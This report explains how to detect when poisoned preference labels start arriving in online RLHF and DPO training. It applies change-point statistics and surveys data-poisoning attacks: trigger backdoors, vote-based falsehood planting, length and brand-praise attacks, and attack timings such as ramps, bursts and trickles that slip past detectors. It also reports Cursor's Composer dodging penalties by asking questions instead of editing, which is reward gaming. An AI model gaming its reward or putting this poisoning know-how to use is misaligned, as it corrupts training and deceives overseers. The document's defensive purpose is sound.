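# Detecting when poisoned labels begin to arrive in human-feedback data

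## Human feedback that never stops arriving, and the problem of dating an attack

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. Companies use it to turn a language model, which at first can only continue a text, into a useful assistant. Most of the judgments are comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some companies keep collecting feedback while the model is in use and retrain on it repeatedly. An attacker who can submit feedback may behave like any other user for months and then start to corrupt the data. Sequential change-point detection, a branch of statistics with roots in factory quality control, aims to detect such a change in noisy data soon after it happens.

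### How a choice between two answers trains a model

A preference label is one person's recorded choice between two model answers to the same prompt. Paid annotators supply many of them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways annotators work at Meta, which runs chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some rank alternative versions of the last reply in a finished conversation. Others chat with the character and judge its replies turn by turn. Meta then drops pairs whose answers differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model does not simply learn that people like long answers.

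The public does similar work for free on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that by January 2024 the site had gathered about 243,000 conversations from 90,000 users and was receiving one to two thousand votes per day.

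These labels are opinions, and reasonable people disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too wordy. When experts re-judged a sample of Arena votes, they agreed with the crowd 73% to 83% of the time. They agreed with each other on 79% of votes in one comparison and 90% in another. So a single surprising label is very weak evidence of an attack.

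A reward model learns from preference labels to predict which answer people will prefer, and with what probability. The usual basis is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, every answer $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, which one can rewrite as a score $r_i$ with $p_i = e^{r_i}$. The probability that a person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is then

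$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring answer a 70% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, summed over all labels.

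Suppose the model gives an answer a 70% chance of being preferred. Under this rule, a label for that answer raises the gap in proportion to 0.3, the probability the model gave the other outcome, and a label against it lowers the gap in proportion to 0.7. If 70 people in 100 prefer the answer, these effects cancel (70 × 0.3 = 30 × 0.7) and the gap stays the same. If an attacker then adds labels against the answer, the gap shrinks, and nothing in the formula separates those labels from honest disagreement.

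The language model is trained last. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies attacks on DPO. Corrupt labels reach the language model with either method. A company that uses DPO can still train a reward model just to monitor its labels.

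### A dataset collected once, and a loop

In offline RLHF, a model trains on a dataset that has already been collected. In online RLHF, it learns from human judgments as they come in. Yang, Lyu and colleagues draw this distinction in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* and note that most work on attacks concerns the offline case. A defender can inspect a finished dataset for as long as they like before training on it, but online training leaves much less time for inspection.

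Cursor, an AI coding tool, can give users several new versions of its coding model, Composer, in a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains the model on live use. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from user interactions with the current version, turns them into reward signals, and adjusts the model's weights. The company then runs automated tests and, if the results are good, releases the new version, or checkpoint. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

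Cursor infers approval from how users behave after an answer instead of collecting pairwise preference labels. Its trials of the method tracked similar signals, such as whether the model's edits stayed in the code and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up. Meta does use pairwise choices, but its loop is much slower, with 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, or roughly one every six weeks. A five-hour loop fed by pairwise labels is therefore a modest extrapolation from two real systems.

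Cursor also had an accident that shows why it is useful to track a statistic over time. Composer learned to avoid bad marks for risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, since it got no penalty for code it had not written. The share of interactions in which it edited code began to fall. Staff were already monitoring that share, so they noticed the fall and changed the reward. A quirk in the scoring had caused the problem, and no attacker was involved.

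### Poisoning, and the moment it starts

A poisoned label is a preference label that someone submits or alters on purpose to steer the trained model. Poisoning labels takes no special access. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with a true statement or a false one depending on the result, then upvotes the false one whenever it comes up. After training on a few hundred such interactions among ordinary feedback, the open models in the experiment repeated the falsehood in unrelated conversations, and their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

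The onset is the position in the stream at which poisoned labels begin to arrive. Write $\nu$ for it, and $\varepsilon$ for the poison fraction, the share of incoming labels that are poisoned from then on. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) models online poisoning by letting each arriving data point be the attacker's with a fixed probability. Adding an onset to that model gives

$$\text{label } t \sim \begin{cases} P_0 & t < \nu \\ (1-\varepsilon)\,P_0 + \varepsilon\, Q & t \ge \nu \end{cases}$$

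where $P_0$ is the distribution of honest labels and $Q$ is whatever the attacker submits. The defender knows $P_0$ roughly, from experience, and does not know $\nu$, $\varepsilon$ or $Q$.

Finding the bad labels in a finished dataset is a different and discouraging task. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of text-to-image models, detectors based on reward scores caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. Random flagging at that rate would have caught 5% of the poisoned pairs. Crude label flips in text data may well be easier to spot than those optimised image pairs, but the same basic problem remains because an honest person could have made almost any choice that an attacker makes.

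Dating the onset is easier than identifying individual poisoned labels, because it can use the combined evidence of many labels. In an invented example, the worked stream, 10,000 independent labels arrive each day, and 70% of them match the choice that a fixed reward model predicts. This 70% agreement rate is realistic, since GPT-4's verdicts matched the crowd's about 76% of the time on Arena. By chance alone, the daily rate has a standard deviation of about 0.46 percentage points, so a day at 68% is more than four standard deviations below normal. Something has almost certainly changed, even though nobody could say which of that day's 3,200 disagreements were dishonest.

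The other difference is that a live monitor has only past labels, while an analyst with a complete record can compare the labels before and after every candidate date. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, make this comparison for Bradley-Terry data and prove that their estimates converge on the true change points as data accumulate. A live monitor must either raise an alarm after each label or wait for the next one, and during an attack, waiting lets more poisoned labels into training. At Cursor's pace, the worked stream would deliver about 2,100 labels per checkpoint. If the alarm came 5,000 labels after the onset, two or three checkpoints trained on poisoned labels would already have been released. People would by then be comparing answers written by a contaminated model, so even the honest labels would have changed.

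### False alarms against delay

The probability of a false alarm, meaning an alarm before the onset, depends on how many honest labels come first. *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) points out that, for any useful detector, this probability gets arbitrarily close to one if the onset comes late enough. Statisticians therefore use the average run length, $\gamma$, instead of limiting the probability as they would in an ordinary test. The average run length is the mean number of labels until a false alarm when nothing has changed, and its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate per label.

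Detection delay is the number of labels that arrive between the onset and the alarm. It varies from run to run and can depend on the labels just before the onset, so theorists usually report a worst-case average. The statistician Gary Lorden's 1971 version is the mean delay for whichever onset and preceding labels make that mean longest.

Shortening the detection delay tends to increase false alarms. A detector that alarms at every label has no delay, but it is as useless as one that never alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) illustrates how waiting for more readings can reveal a small change. It simulates a noisy series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500. The change is not visible in a plot, but a detector that accumulates evidence raises its alarm near reading 1,000.

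Making false alarms much rarer adds modestly to the delay. When $\gamma$ is large, the shortest achievable delay grows only with the logarithm of $\gamma$. In the worked stream, a $\gamma$ of 100,000 labels means a false alarm every ten days on average. Raising it to a million would stretch that to a hundred days and lengthen the delay by only about a fifth.

Ten days is the average gap between false alarms, and individual gaps vary a lot. If false alarms come at a constant rate, each day has about a 10% chance of one, and more than a third of ten-day periods have none. Someone has to investigate every alarm, perhaps with training paused, so a company's choice of $\gamma$ depends on how many investigations its staff can handle. It also depends on how quickly labels arrive. At Arena's pace in early 2024, the same $\gamma$ would mean one false alarm every 50 to 100 days on average, but a delay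 of 5,000 labels would last two and a half to five days instead of half a day.

### What has been tested

*State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) traces efficient procedures for detecting a change to the 1950s and 1960s. One of them is CUSUM, which adds up evidence for a change and restarts at zero whenever the sum turns negative. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, for a given average run length, no detector has a shorter delay than CUSUM by Lorden's measure. The proof assumes independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. With poisoned labels, only the attacker knows the second distribution. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to language models to detect when a model's text starts to contain made-up content, and measures run length and delay in tokens.

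Attacks on preference data also have a large literature. *SAFER* (2025) cites attacks that succeeded by poisoning well under 1% of the labels, and *PoisonBench* (2024) measures how the damage grows with the poison fraction. *SAFER* adds that most of this work demonstrates weaknesses and does little on detection. Most defences try to make training tolerate bad labels, as in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). Such a method can limit the harm without revealing that an attack is under way or when it began.

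Voting platforms come closer because they monitor votes as they arrive, but they screen for bad users. Chatbot Arena's screen compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models and combines the results for each user. Its developers tested it on 25 users they had hand-picked for repetitive or meaningless prompts and on 25 normal users. At the stricter setting, it flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 bad users. The paper's "90% true positive" figure seems to be the share of flagged users who deserved it. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), filtering out suspicious votes weakened the rigging, but the best strategies still raised a model by more than six places. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes a script that got past the live site's bot checks and cast a vote.

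No published study appears to have run a change-point detector on a stream of preference labels in which the start of the poisoning was known. Related experiments each test only part of this problem. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) detects changes in pairwise outcomes as they arrive, but no attacker causes the changes. *Detection of Shilling Attack Based on T-distribution on the Dynamic Time Intervals* (2019) looks for bursts of fake ratings in recommendation systems, but its data are product scores, not preference labels. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), a CUSUM screen on training data for a simulated control task detected crude poisoning but had less power to detect subtle poisoning.

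*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) contains the nearest test. An AI judge scores a product's answers, and the judge changes at position 300 in a stream of 1,200, for instance because its provider has swapped in a newer version. The detectors track the gap between the judge's scores and human scores on a fixed set of items. The common practice of repeating a standard 5% significance test after every observation raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. A detector related to CUSUM, tuned on clean streams, kept false alarms to 8% but detected the version swap in only 8% of runs. Li's own detector, which accumulates evidence like winnings from a series of bets, raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams and detected the swap in 97% of runs, with a median delay of about 500 items.

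The 75% figure should worry anyone who monitors preference labels with a dashboard, because any test repeated often enough without correction will eventually give a false alarm. The detection rates apply less well to poisoned labels, since a new judge version affects every later score, whereas a poisoner controls only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels and can choose them to be hard to notice. Estimates of detection delay for poisoned labels therefore still have to come from calculation.

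## How much poison an attack needs, and how it arrives

A detector is useful only if it catches an attack before the model learns what the attacker wants. Before choosing a detector, a company therefore has to decide how many poisoned labels it can tolerate in its training data. In experiments, the fraction of poisoned labels an attack needs has ranged from 0.5% to 50%. Much of that range comes from differences in the attacker's goal.

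### Why some aims cost more than others

The most ambitious attacker wants to make the model worse at everything. Suppose 70% of honest people prefer one answer to another, and the attacker always votes for the other answer. The less popular answer gets ahead only when $(1-\varepsilon) \times 0.7$ drops below 0.5, which requires a poison fraction $\varepsilon$ of about 29%. An attacker who flips randomly chosen labels needs 50%. Smaller amounts narrow the gap between the two scores but leave the more popular answer ahead.

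An attacker who cares about one subject needs far fewer labels. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 honest labels concern a certain company, with 700 favouring the answer that criticises it and 300 favouring the flattering one. If the attacker adds 500 labels for the flattering answer, it leads 800 to 700. This reverses the preference on that subject with only about 0.5% of all labels poisoned, and leaves the 99,000 labels on other subjects unchanged.

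Other attacks depend on a trigger, a phrase that the attacker plants in the poisoned prompts so that the trained model misbehaves only when the phrase appears. If honest users never write the phrase, there are no honest labels to offset the poisoned ones. The model also behaves normally without the phrase, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the attack.

Experiments on language models also show that general damage takes a lot of poison. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained three models of about 7 billion parameters on 42,537 pairs of more and less harmful answers. Without a trigger, poisoning 25% of the pairs, picked for their influence on the model, did about as much harm as poisoning 50% at random. Tests of defences against general damage still use similar amounts of poison. *TPO* (2026), for example, flips between 10% and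 40% of the training pairs.

### Attacks on one trait or one subject

The early experiments with narrower aims used much less poison. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) aimed only to make a model's answers longer, which costs users more when a provider charges by the token. Their attack, RankPoison, flipped 5% of the labels in a public dataset of about 330,000 safety judgments. LLaMA-7B, trained with the resulting reward model, wrote answers averaging 86 tokens, compared with 63 when the labels were clean.

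The reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, so a routine accuracy check would probably have missed the attack. The attack's effect depended on which labels the attacker flipped. Random flips among the labels that favoured a shorter answer lengthened answers to only 74 tokens and damaged safety more, which makes them easier to notice. At a poison fraction of 1%, carefully chosen flips no longer worked better than random ones.

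In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or disparage a named subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs (1%) to 349,000 pairs from Reddit, or 2,000 poisoned pairs (4.6%) to 44,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. They then trained the model, an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, in three rounds. In each round, it wrote 32 answers per prompt and trained on the one the reward model scored highest.

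An attack counted as successful if mentions of the subject in the intended tone kept rising and reached at least 10% of answers. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. Praise was much easier to induce than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the model came to praise the subject in at least 95% of its answers, often where it was irrelevant. In most experiments, one round of training doubled the number of mentions.

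This attacker had to do more than the 1% figure suggests. The poisoned pairs contained newly written answers, which also went into an earlier training stage, where they made up 5.1% or 2.3% of the examples. A user who can only vote on the model's answers has much less power and would probably need more than 1%.

### Triggers, and how steeply the effect grows

*PoisonBench* covers more models than the other early studies. In one of its two tests, 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs carried a trigger and an answer that mentioned a chosen name, such as Tesla. Across 22 models, the trigger raised the frequency of mentions by an average of 0.7 to 82 percentage points over four names, depending on the model. Without the trigger, the frequency changed by less than two points in most models.

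The benchmark also varies the poison fraction from 0.01% to 5% for three models and two names. It reports a log-linear relation between the fraction and the frequency $f$ with which the model mentions the name:

$$\log f = a\,\varepsilon + b$$

For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, $a$ is 143 and $b$ is −7.41, so each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the share of answers that mention Tesla by about four. The formula gives a share of 0.1% at a poison fraction of 0.5%, 4.5% at 3%, and 79% at 5%.

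*PoisonBench* concludes that even a little poison can change a model dramatically. But for this model and name, the formula gives almost no effect below 1% poison and a steep rise above it. If that pattern held generally, a monitor that stopped an attack at half its intended dose would prevent much more than half the damage.

The formula is unreliable, though. For Qwen-1.5-14b, it predicts mentions of Tesla in about 6% of answers at a 3% poison fraction, but the main experiment measured 65%. The wording of the trigger matters just as much. Across eight triggers at the same 3% poison fraction, the effect on Llama-3-8b ranged from 5 to 97 points. So there is no single fraction below which a trigger attack is harmless.

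### Is direct preference optimization easier to poison?

Pathmanathan and colleagues report the lowest fraction, finding that poisoning 0.5% of the data, or about 212 pairs, was enough to make a DPO-trained model harmful when a trigger appeared. They contrast this with at least 4% for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. They took the 4% figure from earlier work by Rando and Tramèr, but *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) gives that work's figure as 5% or more.

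These figures come from attacks that pick labels in different ways, so they don't by themselves show that DPO is eight times easier to poison than PPO. In the DPO experiments, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers from 1 to 5. With 0.5% of the pairs poisoned and five passes over the data, the average rating was 3.42 when the attacker picked the most influential pairs and 2.26 when the pairs were random. With random pairs, the rating reached 3.43 only when 4% were poisoned, the same fraction as for PPO.

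Picking the influential pairs required a model already trained on a clean copy of the same data. The choice also transferred poorly between models, since the most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two. An insider might be able to pick such pairs, but an anonymous voter probably could not, so 0.5% is a reasonable worst case for DPO but a poor estimate of how much poison a typical attack needs.

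*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using random flips and newer models. On Qwen3 1.7B, a trigger attack on DPO labels succeeded every time at a poison fraction of 2%, but not at lower fractions. Flipping labels for the reward model before PPO had little effect even at 5%. DPO therefore looks more vulnerable than PPO, but by less than the older figures suggest.

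Reward-model poisoning worked against PPO, which had otherwise appeared safe, when the attacker had also poisoned the example answers that the model learns from before preference training. Under the same condition, the DPO attack needed 1% of the labels or less. A company that buys its example answers from outside may therefore be open to attack through those answers as well as through its preference labels.

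Some attacks fail at much higher doses. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the DPO pairs produced the attacker's behaviour in only 30% of tests on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model, even though both models had learned to rank the attacker's answer higher in over 98% of the poisoned pairs. Learning a poisoned preference therefore does not always change what a model writes.

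### What theory adds

An experiment can show how many flipped labels were enough for one attack, but a cleverer attacker might need fewer. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) derive upper and lower bounds on the smallest number of flips that would produce a given reward model. The models they tested describe each answer with 3,072 to 5,120 numerical features. When there are far more labels than features, many different sets of flips produce the same reward model, and some sets are smaller than others.

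In practice, the method reduced the number of flipped labels only modestly. Starting from a RankPoison attack that flipped 5% of the labels, it cut the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of 74,000 pairs and by 20% to 30% on one of 161,000. It achieved no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, which is fewer than the number of features in some of the models. At best, the share of labels flipped fell from 5% to 3.5%, and the smaller attacks on the largest dataset also lost some of their effect. The paper's worst-case theory allows attacks with far fewer flips if training can change the features too, but the paper calls that theory too pessimistic to describe real training.

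For a defender, a guarantee that no attack below a certain size can work would be more useful. Yang and colleagues, in their work on offline DPO, prove one for a simplified model. Flipping one label changes the direction in which training pushes the model's parameters, and the size of that change is at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a fixed setting of DPO. At the attacker's target, the honest labels still pull the model away with some total force $g$. The flips have to cancel that pull, so

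$$\text{number of flips} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

The pull is usually stronger the further the target lies from what honest people want. It also adds up over all the labels, so doubling the dataset roughly doubles the flips required. Yang and colleagues tested their methods on subsets of real data with only 50 and 401 pairs, and nobody can yet compute $g$ for an attacker whose target is unknown. The bound mainly supports thinking of the danger in terms of the fraction of the data that is poisoned.

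Hillel and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the data. In one of their own experiments, Hillel and colleagues placed 200 poisoned examples directly in a training set of 2,000. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open ones. That is a large share of the data, but a single determined person could submit 200 votes.

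### Steps, ramps, bursts and trickles

Most of these experiments mix the poison throughout a finished dataset, so there is no onset to detect. In a live stream, the attacker also chooses the timing. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies an attacker who sees each data point as it arrives, watches how the model responds, and weighs further progress against having to alter more data. Such an attacker has no particular reason to keep the poison fraction constant.

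The table gives four patterns in the worked stream, each of which eventually delivers 500 poisoned labels.

| Arrival | Example at 10,000 labels a day | Time to deliver 500 poisoned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 5% from the onset onwards | 1 day |
| Ramp | Rises from zero by half a percentage point a day | About 4.5 days |
| Burst | Half of all labels for a short time, then none | 2.4 hours |
| Intermittent trickle | 1% on every fifth day, none in between | About 3 weeks |

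Classical change-point theory and the earlier formula for the poisoned stream both assume a step change. The proof that CUSUM is optimal depends on this assumption.

With a ramp, the first poisoned labels carry so little evidence that it is hard to tell when the attack began, and the detection delay depends on how fast the poisoned fraction rises. A burst can end before enough evidence accumulates to raise an alarm, and the honest labels that follow pull the statistic back to normal. A trickle can repeatedly escape detection in the same way, because CUSUM's sum tends to fall back to zero during the clean days. A detector tuned for a step may still catch all three, but its theoretical delay no longer applies.

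An attack on a learning system may also fade over time. In a study of online RLHF, Yang and colleagues simulated a learner that moves around an 11-by-11 grid and receives feedback on which moves people prefer. An attacker who altered the feedback taught it to move down instead of right. The number of altered replies grew more slowly than the number of moves, and the theory puts a limit on the total. Once the learner favours the attacker's choice, it rarely makes a move that the attacker needs to punish. The simulated attack began at the start of training and involved no language model. If the pattern also holds for language models and for attacks that begin later, the fraction of poisoned labels would be highest just after the attack begins, when detection is most useful.

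### From a threat to a budget

A company can use these results to set a limit on how many poisoned labels it will let into training before an alarm. The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose the attack to guard against, including its aim, the training method and the attacker's access to the data.
2. Find the lowest poison fraction $q$ that worked in a comparable experiment.
3. Multiply it by the number of labels $W$ in the training set, which gives the budget $B = qW$.
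4. Divide the budget by the poison fraction $\varepsilon$ that the attacker might sustain. The result, $B/\varepsilon$, is the longest tolerable detection delay for a step.

For a training set of 100,000 labels, which is ten days of the worked stream, a $q$ of 0.5% gives a budget of 500 labels for a trigger attack on DPO by someone who can pick the most influential labels. Sanderson and colleagues' 2% gives 2,000 for random flips, and Best-of-Venom's 1% gives 1,000 for an attack on one subject. General damage would take 10,000 or more. A company worried about several of these attacks has to plan for the smallest budget. Attacks on a public leaderboard need a separate calculation in votes, and training methods that tolerate flipped labels, such as those in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, may allow a larger budget.

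With a budget of 500 poisoned labels, an attack that supplies 5% of the labels must be detected within 10,000 labels, or one day. At 2%, the limit is two and a half days, and at 0.5% it is ten. If the company always trains on the latest 100,000 labels, a steady attack below 0.5% never exceeds the budget, because old poisoned labels drop out as fast as new ones arrive, so the detector can ignore it. If the company keeps every label and the absolute count of poisoned labels matters, any steady attack eventually exceeds the budget, however low its rate.

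The disagreement over whether the count or the fraction of poisoned labels matters makes the budget uncertain by more than a factor of two. The 0.5% result came from 212 pairs in a set of 42,537. If the fraction matters, the budget for a set of 100,000 labels is 500, but if the count matters, it stays near 212 however large the set becomes. The smaller number is safer, and against an attacker who poisons 5% of the labels, it cuts the tolerable delay to about 4,200 labels, or ten hours.

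The published fractions also come from fixed datasets, and a model retrained in a loop may respond differently. It could be more vulnerable, since each round of training in Best-of-Venom amplified the poison. But honest labels could undo some of the damage. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training almost completely suppressed a trigger planted at an earlier stage, although a small amount of fresh poison brought it back. No published experiment appears to have measured which effect is stronger when the poison starts partway through a stream of human labels. Until one does, a company should treat its budget as an order-of-magnitude estimate and aim to raise the alarm well before the budget runs out.

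## Choosing what to measure in each label

A preference label is evidence about poisoning only if a company has some idea of what an honest person would have chosen. The company therefore has to turn each label into a number whose average it knows under normal conditions. How it calculates that number determines which attacks any detector can catch.

### Agreement with a reward model

The measurement that takes the least work is whether each label agrees with a reward model. The model scores both answers, and the one with the higher score is the favourite. For label $t$, $x_t = 1$ if the labeller chose the favourite and $x_t = 0$ otherwise. The agreement rate is the average of $x_t$. It covers every label and needs no extra human work, only a reward model score for each answer.

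Suppose honest labels match with probability $a$, and an attacker flips each label with probability $\varepsilon$ without looking at it. A label then matches if it matched before and escaped the flip, or if it was a mismatch and the attacker flipped it:

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon = a - \varepsilon(2a-1)$$

In the example stream, randomly flipping 5% of labels lowers the match rate from 70% to 68%. The drop is less than 5 points because the flips create 30 new matches for every 70 they destroy. An attacker with access to the stored labels could flip only matches, which would lower the rate to $a - \varepsilon$, or 65%. An attacker who can only vote, and always votes against the favourite, lowers it by less, because some of the honest labels those votes replace would have been mismatches anyway.

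| Attack on the worked stream | New agreement rate | Value | Drop, in daily standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 5% of labels at random | $a - \varepsilon(2a-1)$ | 68.0% | 4.4 |
| Flip 5%, all of which would have matched | $a - \varepsilon$ | 65.0% | 10.9 |
| Cast 5% of the votes, always against the favourite | $a(1-\varepsilon)$ | 66.5% | 7.6 |
| Flip 5%, all on near-ties | $a - 0.04\,\varepsilon$ | 69.8% | 0.4 |
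| Cast 0.5% of the votes, all on prompts with a rare trigger and against the favourite | $a(1-\varepsilon)$ | 69.65% | 0.8 |

The near-tie attacker flips labels towards some trait, such as length, regardless of which answer the model favours. If honest people match the model on only 52% of these pairs, the flips create almost as many matches as they destroy. They can still do damage, because a few votes are enough to reverse a near-tie. The trigger attack is hard to notice because it is small. Even though all 50 of its daily labels are mismatches, their effect is smaller than ordinary day-to-day variation.

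More generally, if poisoned labels match the favourite at a rate $b$, the pooled rate falls by $\varepsilon(a-b)$. Poisoned labels that match 70% of the time don't change the pooled rate.

Random flips are easier to detect with a better reward model, because the drop in agreement they cause is proportional to $2a-1$. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models with human choices in four subject areas. The in-house model of LM Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, picked the human winner 72% to 88% of the time, and a public model did so 57% to 71% of the time. At an agreement rate of 60%, 5% random flips lower the rate by only one percentage point, and detecting the change takes between four and five times as many labels as it does at 70%.

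### Why the model has to stay frozen

Measuring agreement with the latest reward model can hide poisoning, because companies retrain these models and a version trained on poisoned labels learns to predict them. In the trigger example, a frozen model disagrees with all 50 poisoned labels a day, but a retrained model that has learned the trigger agrees with all of them. The pooled agreement rate then rises to 70.15%, slightly above normal.

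*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) shows this happening to a reward model. The model trained on clean labels picked the human-preferred answer 73% of the time. Models trained on poisoned labels kept their accuracy on ordinary prompts but scored the harmful answer above the safe one when the trigger was present. The monitor therefore needs its own reward model, trained on labels from before the monitored period and never updated on new ones.

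Li and colleagues tested how much a clean reference helps detection. They changed 0.5% to 5% of the results in a set of model evaluations from bad to good, then looked for entries that differed from a statistical model's predictions. When they had fitted that model to the original data, an altered reward score looked more suspicious than an unaltered one 93% to 98% of the time. When they refitted it to the altered data, detection was weaker but still better than chance, because the model had partly fitted the changes. Detection would probably be less accurate for subtle poisoning of human votes, because these alterations were large, affected the worst answers, and were made to scores from a reward model.

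A frozen model, however, becomes outdated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two causes among its common sources of error in preference data: annotators' labels change over time, and a model in training starts to produce unusual answers. New product features can also make a frozen model outdated. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested existing reward models on answers that drew on a chatbot's memories of its user. The models predicted users' clear preferences only 58.8% of the time on average, while a model trained on such judgments reached 72.8%.

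If 10% of the stream in the worked example switched to answers of this kind, and the frozen model matched 58.8% of those labels, the agreement rate would drop to 68.9%. Without any attack, that drop would be more than half as large as the one caused by randomly flipping 5% of labels. So a company has to replace the frozen model occasionally, preferably with one trained on labels it has had time to check. If poisoned labels get into that training set, the new baseline will include the attack.

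### Adjusting for easy and hard pairs

The agreement rate also depends on how hard the comparisons are. Suppose half the pairs are hard, with a 55% chance that people choose the favourite, and half are easy, with an 85% chance. The agreement rate is 70%. If the share of easy pairs rises to 60%, the rate rises to 73%. If an attacker then flips 5% of labels at random, the rate falls to 70.7%, near its original level, and the monitor shows nothing wrong.

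The residual removes this problem by comparing each label with its own predicted probability. If the model gives the favourite a probability $p_t$, the residual is

$$r_t = x_t - p_t$$

When labels are honest and the probabilities are accurate, the residual averages zero whatever the mix of easy and hard pairs. In the example, the attack moves this average to −0.023. The residual is also slightly less noisy than the agreement rate, because it removes the variation from drawing easy or hard pairs.

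DualEval standardises the residual for right-or-wrong test results by dividing it by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}$. Doing the same for preference labels would give more weight to surprising choices. A vote against a 95% favourite would count as −4.4 and a vote against a 55% favourite as −1.1. This helps detect an attacker who reverses clear-cut safety judgments, but flips on near-ties remain almost undetectable.

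Residuals take no more computation than matches, but they require the model to get the probabilities right as well as the favourites. If people choose the model's 70% favourites only 66% of the time, those pairs have an average residual of −0.04 before any attack starts. The calibration CUSUM, which a later section covers along with alarm thresholds, accumulates evidence from such gaps.

### How much honest people vary

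The reward model's errors explain only some of the 30% of honest labels that don't match its predictions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, with 74% agreement where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

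This limits any predictor's accuracy. Someone who chooses one answer with probability $p$ repeats their choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. So even a perfect model of these people could match at most about 80% of their labels. The sample is small, but it suggests that a 70% agreement rate is not far from the maximum.

Different people agree with each other at similar or slightly higher rates. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between human annotators on 300 samples. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs, and the researchers dropped one for agreeing less with the rest. Among the other five, 63% of disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. When two annotators both picked a side, the average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.68, which corresponds to 84% raw agreement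 if the two options are equally common. A company that allows ties would therefore do well to leave them out of the agreement rate and track their share separately.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how consistently individual annotators scored similar material on a 100-point scale, counting a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent, and the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, the figures were 35.7% and 36.7%. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

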